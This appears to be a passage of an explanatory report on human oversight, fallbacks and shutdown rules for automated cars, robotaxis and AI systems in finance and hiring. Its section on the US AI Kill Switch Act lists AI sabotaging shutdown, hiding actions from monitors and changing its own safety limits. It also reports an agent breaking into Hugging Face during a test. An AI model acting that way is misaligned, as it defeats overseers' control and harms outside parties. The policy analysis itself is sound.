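The 18-second delay is close to the 19 seconds that a car under Regulation 157 might take to stop, but the risks are very different. At 120 km/h, a car travels 600 metres in 18 seconds. If a lorry has broken down within that distance, a conditionally automated car should detect it by itself, but in a partially automated car nobody may be watching the road.

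Regulation 171 also has a weakness that the San Antonio crash exposed. A glance at the road as short as 0.2 seconds can count as renewed attention, and the shortest of that driver's last three glances lasted 0.2 seconds. Manufacturers must address repeated short glances away, for example by requiring a longer look back at the road, but the regulation leaves the details to them. If the driver ignores the warnings and the car has to begin stopping more than once, the car must block the system for the rest of the trip.

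The original text of UN R171 had no rules for hands-free driving. A first set of amendments allows cars to skip the hands-on requests and start manoeuvres themselves, according to *UN R171* (2024) on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that collects documents from the UN's vehicle meetings. According to ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), a UN working party backed further rules in January 2026 that let cars overtake without the driver's confirmation, hands-free on motorways and with hands on the wheel elsewhere.

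The European Transport Safety Council objects that a camera can tell where drivers are looking but not whether they are thinking about the road. Regulation 171 includes the same caveat. *UN R171* (GlobalAutoRegs, 2025) reports that at the January meeting, Norway's representative welcomed the better driver monitoring but worried that the new hands-free features came too close to automated driving. China's representative asked for evidence that the earlier version had been safe enough. The head of the task force replied that each round of amendments added new uses and was not meant to correct safety problems. The working party's chair said that safety data would be welcome, which suggests that the working party had little.

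### The 2026 rules for automated driving

In June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum adopted its first general rules for automated driving, including driverless cars. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that automated cars must drive at least as well as a competent human. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by a car-security company, explains that the rules separate features that need a "fallback user" from features that don't. A feature that needs one must check that the user is ready before handing over control. If nobody responds, the car must bring itself to a safe state.

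These rules contain fewer numbers than Regulation 157. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, notes that the draft set no quantitative performance requirements. Instead, the manufacturer has to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that no unreasonable risk remains.

The forum adopted the rules in two forms. Regulation 185 is for countries that approve cars before sale. It can't take effect before the end of January 2027, because the formal notice, dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object (United Nations, 2026). It will fail if more than a fifth of them object. UN News had expected it to take effect in about a month. The other form is a global technical regulation that each country may write into its own law.

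The United States belongs to the agreement behind the second form, but the vote does not change American law. In March 2026 the country had no federal regulation of automated driving comparable to the UN's, according to Sidley, so no federal rule set a minimum like the UN's 10 seconds. In July, NHTSA reported in *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) that it had started work on performance requirements. China is writing its own regulation. Its representative told the UN that the regulation is based on the global draft but more detailed, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

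Few conditionally automated cars have reached customers. Honda leased 100 in Japan in 2021, Germany approved Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot under Regulation 157 later that year, and BMW followed in 2024. Driverless taxis have grown much faster, and they have no driver to alert.

### When the person alerted is somewhere else

A driverless car that can't decide what to do usually stops or slows and contacts a remote worker. Blasting News' *Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, has about 70 of these workers in the United States and the Philippines. They look at the situation and suggest what the car should do, but they don't steer. In the terms used earlier, the worker is a gate, because the car waits for an answer.

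The signal takes about 150 milliseconds to reach an American worker and 250 to reach one abroad. This delay hardly matters when the worker is advising a waiting car, but it would matter for steering, since a car at 50 km/h moves about 3.5 metres in 250 milliseconds, before the worker has begun to react. Tesla does let some staff drive its robotaxis remotely. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla robotaxis stall as Musk’s self-driving hype hits real-world traffic* (2026), two of the 17 incidents Tesla had reported were low-speed crashes by these remote drivers.

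A remote worker's advice can also be wrong. Blasting News describes a case the NTSB reported, in which a worker told a Waymo car to drive past a school bus with its warning lights flashing. The worker made this dangerous mistake despite having no need to hurry, and the car did not correct it.

### One worker, many cars

Miller (2026), in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, gives an idea of the size of Waymo's fleet. With 70 workers, that is about 57 cars each. Whether this is enough depends on how often cars ask for help and how long each answer takes. The average number of workers busy at any moment is

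cars × requests per car per hour × minutes per request / 60

Suppose each car sends a request once every two hours and each answer takes a minute. With 4,000 cars, the average number of busy workers is 4,000 × 0.5 × 1 / 60, or about 33. If the requests are independent, that number varies by about 6 either way, and the chance that all 70 workers are busy is less than one in a million.

Sharing the workers makes this possible. If each worker handled a separate group of 57 cars, they would be busy nearly half the time, and nearly half of all requests would have to wait. With one shared pool, busy periods for some cars overlap with quiet periods for others.

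That stops working when many cars need help for the same reason. Suppose the traffic lights fail in one part of a city, and 300 cars there each meet a dark signal after every three minutes of driving and request a minute's help. Answering them without delay would take 300 × 1 / 4, or 75 workers. The other 3,700 cars still need about 31, for a total of 106. If the company serves those other cars first, 39 workers remain, and they can answer 39 requests a minute. Each of the 300 cars then gets help once every 7.7 minutes, of which it spends three driving, one being helped and 3.7 waiting for help at a junction.

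Fewer than a tenth of the cars would have caused this. Hiring more workers helps, but the number needed grows with the size of the emergency, so a company that staffs for ordinary days will have too few workers on the worst days. A better solution would be to remove the need for 300 separate answers, for example by letting one worker set a rule for every car in the area or by keeping cars out of the area.

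### San Francisco without traffic lights

On a Saturday in December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to more than 130,000 customers in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo had more than 800 cars in the Bay Area, according to Jacobs in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*. The cars' software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. In a blog post a few days later, Waymo said that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day but sometimes asked a remote worker to confirm the decision. A surge in these requests created a backlog.

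GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by the magazine Fast Company, reports that Waymo cars stopped for two minutes or more nearly 1,600 times, and that people had to move about 60 of them by hand. Six blocked a junction at Fisherman's Wharf. One held up an ambulance for 40 minutes, and firefighters on their way to the substation spent several minutes freeing another.

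City dispatchers called Waymo 31 times and spent almost three hours on the line. The mayor couldn't get through at first either, and eventually messaged one of Waymo's chief executives to demand that the company suspend its service, which it did. San Francisco couldn't shut the service down itself, and it was slow to reach someone at Waymo who could. Suspending the service could stop new trips, but it couldn't clear a car already stuck in a junction.

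The outage fits the queueing example well, though the published figures don't separate cars waiting for a worker from cars trapped by gridlock. Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so they could cross dark junctions more decisively, which in effect answers the question once for the whole fleet instead of having workers answer it for each car.

The reports of Waymo's 2026 stoppages mostly describe single cars, and none describes anything on that scale. By March, Blasting News had counted at least six recent occasions when police or firefighters had to move a stuck car. In one, a highway patrol officer drove a Waymo off a motorway near a fire about 30 minutes after the call for help. San Francisco's head of emergency management complained that her crews were becoming Waymo's default roadside assistance. By August the cars were running in 15 American cities and still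 encountering situations they were not prepared to handle, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

Because every car runs much the same software, a gap in it affects them all. Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars in June 2026 after several incidents in which cars drove past closed ramps into construction sites. The same mistake by a human driver would involve only that driver, but these few incidents revealed a fault in almost the whole fleet.

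### The car that pulled over

In October 2023 a driverless car's fallback injured someone in San Francisco. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles found that it had dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7 mph.

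Pulling over after a minor collision makes sense because it clears the road, but the software had wrongly classified this one as a side impact. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change the software so that they would stay put after a collision like this. The department said it suspended Cruise's permits partly because the company had not told it about the second movement. The Los Angeles Times traces the eventual closure of Cruise's robotaxi business to the crash.

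The car had already stopped, so even a slow human response would have been enough if the car had waited for someone to check that the road around it was clear. A worker looking through the car's cameras might not have seen the woman underneath, but the car would at least have stayed still while they looked. In the power cut, the same caution blocked junctions and delayed an ambulance. Whether a stopped car should wait for permission depends on whether standing still or moving on bad information would do more harm, and a car that misunderstands its situation can't judge that reliably.

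### Should a car ever depend on a quick response?

Frank Mütze, ETSC's automation specialist, says that having drivers supervise a machine for long periods and then intervene in a split second is "a recipe for disaster". The evidence on takeover times and the crashes in which nobody braked support him. Regulation 157 largely avoids this by requiring the car to handle sudden events and giving the driver at least 10 seconds to take over in most other situations.

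The usual reply is that a car that stops by itself becomes a hazard. The two Fords each hit a stationary car in a live lane. The danger depends on the traffic and on how long the car stays there. GSMinfo quotes an estimate by Missy Cummings, a professor at George Mason University, that a stuck robotaxi takes about 20 minutes to deal with. On a lane that carries 1,000 vehicles an hour, about 330 would come up behind it in that time. If one driver in 10,000 failed to react, the chance of a crash would be about 3%. Clearing the car in two minutes would cut that to about 0.3%.

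The risk is much smaller in a slow traffic jam, which may be why Regulation 157 originally limited these systems to 60 km/h. A car may now go faster only if it can change lanes during the minimal risk manoeuvre, so that it might reach the hard shoulder. It may still stop in its own lane if that is the safest place available. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, which contains proposed guidance for the new UN rules, lists these possible endings: stopping in the lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the motorway and driving to the nearest parking space.

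Stopping can be dangerous, so it makes sense to build cars that can reach a better place to stop, and to send help quickly when they can't. The danger is a weak reason to rely on the driver instead, because if the driver doesn't respond, the car must either stop eventually or carry on with no one in control, and carrying on is usually worse. People can still help with decisions that can wait, such as how to get around a fallen tree, as long as the car is stopped somewhere safe.

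It may be hard to find out how often cars stop somewhere unsafe. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a comment on the draft rules, points out that manufacturers must report when a car fails to reach a safe state, but not when it completes its stop in a dangerous place or comes into conflict with other traffic on the way there.

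## What do laws and regulators require?

Rules for share trading and automated cars name specific controls, and some of the car rules set times in seconds. Hospitals, lenders, employers and public agencies mostly work under broader texts that cover many kinds of AI. The most detailed of these on human intervention is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which will not apply before December 2027. The Reserve Bank of India's *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026* (2026) is a draft for banks and other lenders in India. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology's *AI RMF Core* (2023) is part of a voluntary framework, and the House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is a bill about the most powerful general-purpose models.

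| Requirement | EU AI Act | Indian draft | NIST framework | AI Kill Switch Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A way to override an output | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A way to stop the system | Yes, in a safe state | Yes, including a kill switch | Yes | Yes, wholly or in part |
| A fallback | Backup plans are optional | Yes | The system must be able to fail safely | Regulators must consider it |
| An understandable output | Yes | Yes, to a level the lender sets | Yes | No |
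| A competent overseer | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Proof that the arrangement works | Assessment before sale | Periodic review | Regular evaluation | Government audit after an order |

The last row is the weakest because none of the four texts sets a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. An assessment can still confirm that a stop button exists and that someone is responsible for pressing it.

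### Article 14, clause by clause

The AI Act's high-risk systems include software that sorts job applicants, assesses creditworthiness or prices life and health insurance, as well as some medical devices. Article 14 requires the developer to design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The developer can build the controls into the system or specify measures for the organisation that uses it. Either way, the people overseeing the system must be able to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate".

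Under clause (a), overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, and to monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions. Users of the second Epic sepsis model, for example, would need to know that a score of 60 doesn't mean a 60% risk.

Clause (b) requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. This is a modest requirement, and a developer could arguably meet it with a warning in the instructions. However, the standing disclaimer on AI advice did little to improve people's judgement.

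Clause (c) requires that overseers be able to interpret the output correctly, given the interpretation tools available. It doesn't require the developer to explain every output. Telling nurses that about one alert in eight is right, as with the first Epic model at Michigan, might help them more than listing the input weights.

Under clause (d), overseers must be able to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. The clause sets no limit on how much time or effort this may take. It is unclear whether it would allow a hurdle like the one on the Allegheny hotline, where a worker needed a supervisor's approval to leave a flagged case uninvestigated. Reversing an output also achieves little once somebody has acted on it, for instance when an employer has already hired another applicant.

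Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act requires a way to intervene in a high-risk AI system, or to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state. The Act doesn't define a safe state, which is much harder to identify for a hospital ward than for a factory machine. Article 14 also doesn't require anything to take over once the system stops. Article 15, on robustness, mentions backup plans only as one option.

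Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that when a system remotely identifies people from faces or other biometric data, at least two competent people separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. If each checker wrongly accepted 30% of false matches and their mistakes were independent, both would accept only 9%. But a face that fools one checker is more likely to fool the other, so the real figure would probably be between 9% and 30%.

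Article 26 of the EU AI Act also requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. If the organisation has reason to think that the system endangers people's health, safety or rights, it must tell the developer and the authorities and suspend use of the system. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring organisations to switch off a model when an alert fires, but it doesn't specify how strong the evidence must be.

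### How recruiters would apply it

Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with an Italian bank to turn these articles into questions a developer can answer. They consider the Act's operational guidance limited. Their example is a system that extracts information from CVs, scores each applicant against the job description and gives recruiters a ranked shortlist. The recruiters make the final decision, so in principle they can override any score or ranking.

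In practice, recruiters may see only the shortlist. If 500 people apply and the system shortlists 20, a recruiter who reads those 20 carefully can remove a poor candidate but will not see any good ones among the other 480. To catch wrongful rejections, someone would have to read a sample of the rejected applications, which clause (d) does not expressly require.

Punzi and colleagues are more concerned with missing information. The developer may have built the recruitment system on a general-purpose model from another company, which keeps the model's inner workings secret. The developer then struggles to document the limits that overseers are supposed to understand under clause (a), and the employer using the system knows even less. The developer is still responsible for complying with the high-risk rules.

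### When the European duties start

The duties for recruitment, credit and similar systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. Nine days before that date, the EU published an amendment postponing them, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new start date as 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, which also covers education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices and lifts, the date is 2 August 2028. Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) adds that AI in products under the EU's machinery law is no longer directly subject to the high-risk rules.

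The main reasons for the delay were late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. The standards are supposed to explain how to comply in practice. Once the EU lists a standard in its Official Journal, authorities will presume that a developer who follows it meets the duties it covers. In July 2026 the standards committee had still not published them, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026). Developers therefore had no official European benchmark for how quickly a stop button should work or how to check that an overseer is competent. The new dates don't depend on the standards, so the duties could start before the standards are published.

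Many systems already in use may be exempt from these duties. As Legal 500 explains, a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities don't get this open-ended exemption. If a private lender's credit model drifts in 2028, the lender has an incentive to leave it alone, because redesigning it could make Article 14 apply.

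### India's guidance for lenders

The Reserve Bank of India published its draft on 24 June 2026 and invited comments for a month. The draft covered nearly every kind of lender, from the largest commercial banks to rural co-operatives, and every model they use, including rented ones.

The draft asked each lender to set a threshold for how explainable a model's outputs must be, with higher thresholds for models that drive important decisions or significantly affect customers. It defined explainability as a model's ability to express the important factors behind its results in an understandable way. It didn't specify a unit of measurement or a test of whether staff can use the explanations to spot errors. Explanations helped people only weakly in the experiments, so a model could meet its threshold without making its overseers any better at overriding it.

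The draft is more promising on models that can't be fully explained. It called for extra validation and testing, continuous monitoring, limits on use, and ways to corroborate outputs before anyone relies on them. A lender could corroborate credit decisions by running a simple scorecard alongside the model and sending disagreements to a person. Suppose the model is wrong on 8% of 1,000 applications, the scorecard is wrong on 12%, and their errors are independent.

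- Both are wrong on about 10 applications (0.08 × 0.12 × 1,000), and these go through unnoticed.
- They disagree on about 181, which a loan officer reviews.
- They agree on the right answer for the other 810 or so.

The model alone makes 80 errors. With this check, 10 remain, plus any the officer makes among the 181. The gain would be smaller in practice, because both would draw on much the same credit records and so share some mistakes. But unlike an explanation, this check doesn't rely on the officer to notice a bad reason.

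The draft also asked for mechanisms to override, suspend or deactivate AI models, "including kill-switch arrangements". Lenders' continuity plans were to cover models that fail, become unavailable or get worse, with fallbacks such as manual work or a substitute model. Overseers needed enough expertise to challenge a model's output, and oversight arrangements had to allow for automation bias and decision fatigue. Contracts with outside vendors had to provide for continuity and exit. However, the draft didn't ask for a right to suspend a vendor's model without the vendor's consent, which the EU's markets regulator recommends for trading firms.

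Under two of its duties, lenders were to review overrides, incidents and near misses periodically, and people were also to check the model's outputs and decisions for anomalies. Only the second review could find wrong outputs that nobody overrode. Near misses are worth reviewing because luck alone may have prevented harm.

Mint's *RBI makes bank boards accountable for AI model risks, allows more flexibility* reports that the central bank issued the final guidance on 3 December 2026 without a deadline for implementing it. The guidance keeps the provisions on human oversight, kill switches, regular reviews of outputs and measures against blind reliance. The central bank rejected requests for uniform standards on kill switches and human oversight. In exceptional circumstances, and with suitable controls, lenders may now deploy a model before validating it.

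The final version excludes fixed, rule-based systems from its definition of a model if they use no statistical, financial or similar techniques. Lenders therefore don't have to treat every simple calculator as a model, but the exclusion might well also cover order-routing software like the program that ruined Knight. Lenders still have a much vaguer duty to apply "appropriate risk management" to such tools if they are material to the business.

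Press reports disagree about who approves high-risk models under the RBI's final guidance. *RBI Issues Model-Risk Guidance Covering AI and Third-Party Systems* (EconoTimes, 2026) names the board's risk committee, as the draft did, while *RBI eases third-party model validation norms, sets additional AI safeguards* (Kumari, 2026) names a committee of senior managers. Kumari is probably right, because the EconoTimes report also describes a board-approved "framework", which the final text replaced with a policy, according to Mint.

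### American guidance

Under Manage 2.4, the item on stopping in NIST's framework, organisations should have mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" AI systems whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with their intended use, and should make sure that people understand who is responsible for using those mechanisms. "Supersede" suggests that something else takes the system's place, so this is one of the few provisions to cover both stopping a system and replacing it. Other items cover human oversight, operators' skills, and plans for appeals, overrides and recovery after an incident. Organisations can choose which items to use, and NIST is revising the framework.

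The trigger in Manage 2.4 depends on evidence of poor performance or outcomes. Borrowers may take a year or more to default, so a lender that waited for outcomes before overriding its credit model would keep approving bad loans. Another item, Measure 2.6, partly makes up for this by calling for safety metrics that reflect real-time monitoring and response times to failures, but it gives no target for either.

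American banks have had separate guidance on models since 2011, from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. In unusually specific terms, the agencies asked banks to examine why staff had overridden a model and to track how the overrides turned out. They treated a high override rate, or overrides that consistently improved results, as a sign that the model might need rebuilding. A bank cannot track the outcome of every override, because it never learns whether an applicant its staff rejected would have repaid.

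US supervisors have since revised the guidance. The new version leaves out generative AI and AI agents, according to Certavixx Technologies, a company that responded to a consultation by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors risks to the financial system. The company worries that separate teams will handle an agent's cybersecurity, data, conduct and other risks, with nobody accountable for the whole. Each team would then see only part of a problem, and none would have clear authority to switch the agent off. Kumari reports that India's final guidance, by contrast, adds safeguards for models that generate content or can act on their own.

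### Could a government order a shutdown?

In all these texts, the organisation that develops or uses a model decides when to stop it, although regulators may have powers of their own. The AI Kill Switch Act, a US bill that has not become law, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a model to be stopped. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill, H.R. 9917, on 23 July 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that it was still with the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, and that Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends.

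The bill covers AI systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop, at US cloud prices. It applies to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million in revenue from it in the previous calendar year. These companies would have to be able to stop the model from running, cut off all users or particular accounts, and shut the model down. The department would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one capability, or moving users to a backup or earlier version.

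The department could issue an emergency order after determining that one of four kinds of incident had occurred:

- The AI system sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- Its unintended conduct killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It concealed a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions without permission.

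The company would carry out the order itself, and the government would have no direct way to switch off the model, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. The company would also have to preserve the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) and its operating records, tell users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. Officials would then check its compliance. The company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and the department would have five days to answer. No answer would count as a refusal, and the order would stay in force throughout. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court.

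Stopping a credit model is much easier for a bank than stopping a general-purpose model is for the company that provides it. The bank knows what its model does and can go back to an older scorecard or to loan officers. If the evidence against the model turns out to be wrong, the bank has lost some days of fast decisions. A general-purpose model may be drafting letters for one customer and helping to run a hospital's software for another, and the provider may not know which uses are critical. Each customer has to arrange its own fallback. An earlier version of the model could be a substitute, but it may have the same fault, as Knight's old code did.

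The larger side effects of a shutdown are a reason to demand stronger evidence, but the potential harm from leaving the model running is also larger. By the rule used to set alert thresholds, if a failure would be 1,000 times as bad as a needless shutdown, the shutdown is worthwhile once the probability of failure passes about 0.1%. The bill sets a much higher bar by allowing an emergency order only after one of the listed incidents has occurred, which protects companies from orders based on suspicion alone. Some of these incidents, such as sabotaging a shutdown, are warning signs that may come before any serious harm. A company could act on weaker evidence by itself, but it would bear the consequences if it was wrong.

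Read literally, the definitions might not cover a model released this year until next year, because it has no revenue from last year. By then, its developer may have replaced it. Whether this happens depends largely on whether successive versions count as one system, and the department could adjust the definitions by rule. Shutting down a hosted service also doesn't stop people from using copies of a model they have already downloaded.

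The bill might not have covered an incident that OpenAI disclosed two days before the bill was introduced. During an internal evaluation, an autonomous agent built on OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Broadband Breakfast, the breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, whereas the bill excludes incidents in structured testing and applies to systems that companies offer to others. One could argue that the breach was no longer part of the test once the agent reached a real company's computers, but the bill's wording doesn't settle this.

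Defying an emergency order could bring fines of up to $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion over a year. A company whose annual revenue from the model exceeds that would lose more revenue by obeying a full shutdown than it would pay in fines. However, its lost profit could be smaller than its lost revenue, and the government could also ask a court to enforce the order.

The bill sets no conditions for ending an order. Unlike a trading firm with its own written restart conditions, the company and its customers would not know in advance what evidence would be enough to turn the model back on.

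### What the texts leave open

None of the four texts specifies a response time, an acceptable rate of false alarms or a schedule of drills. Even the House bill only requires a company to preserve records, notify users and confirm its compliance "as soon as practicable".

Regulators have good reasons to keep duties general. India's central bank argues that controls should vary with a lender's size and complexity and with the risk of each model. A fraud model that approves or blocks 100 card payments a second makes 60,000 decisions in ten minutes, so stopping it within ten minutes may be far too slow. A lender that decides 50 mortgage applications a day could wait until the next morning to stop its model and still reopen the affected cases before paying out any money. A single time limit for both would be too loose for the fraud model or needlessly strict for the mortgage model.

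Regulators can also choose fixed numbers badly, as with the 0.2-second glance in the UN rules for partially automated cars. Once a number is in a regulation, it may take years to correct.

An organisation can comply with a general duty on paper without knowing whether its safeguard works. Knight, for example, had reviewed and certified its controls. Green's objection to human oversight rules also applies, since a duty to appoint a competent overseer doesn't show that anyone can do the job. The Indian draft called for lenders to test how a model behaves under stress, but not whether staff could stop it and carry on without it.

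Regulators could require each organisation to set its own numerical standards for overriding or switching off a model. A lender might commit to switching off its fraud model within two minutes of a confirmed fault, state how many false alarms its staff can handle, and rehearse the switch to its fallback twice a year. The regulator would then check the reasoning behind these numbers and the results of the rehearsals. American brokers already work under a limited version of this approach, in which they set their own trading limits but must be able to justify them. The rehearsals would also show the lender whether its loan officers can still assess an application without the model.
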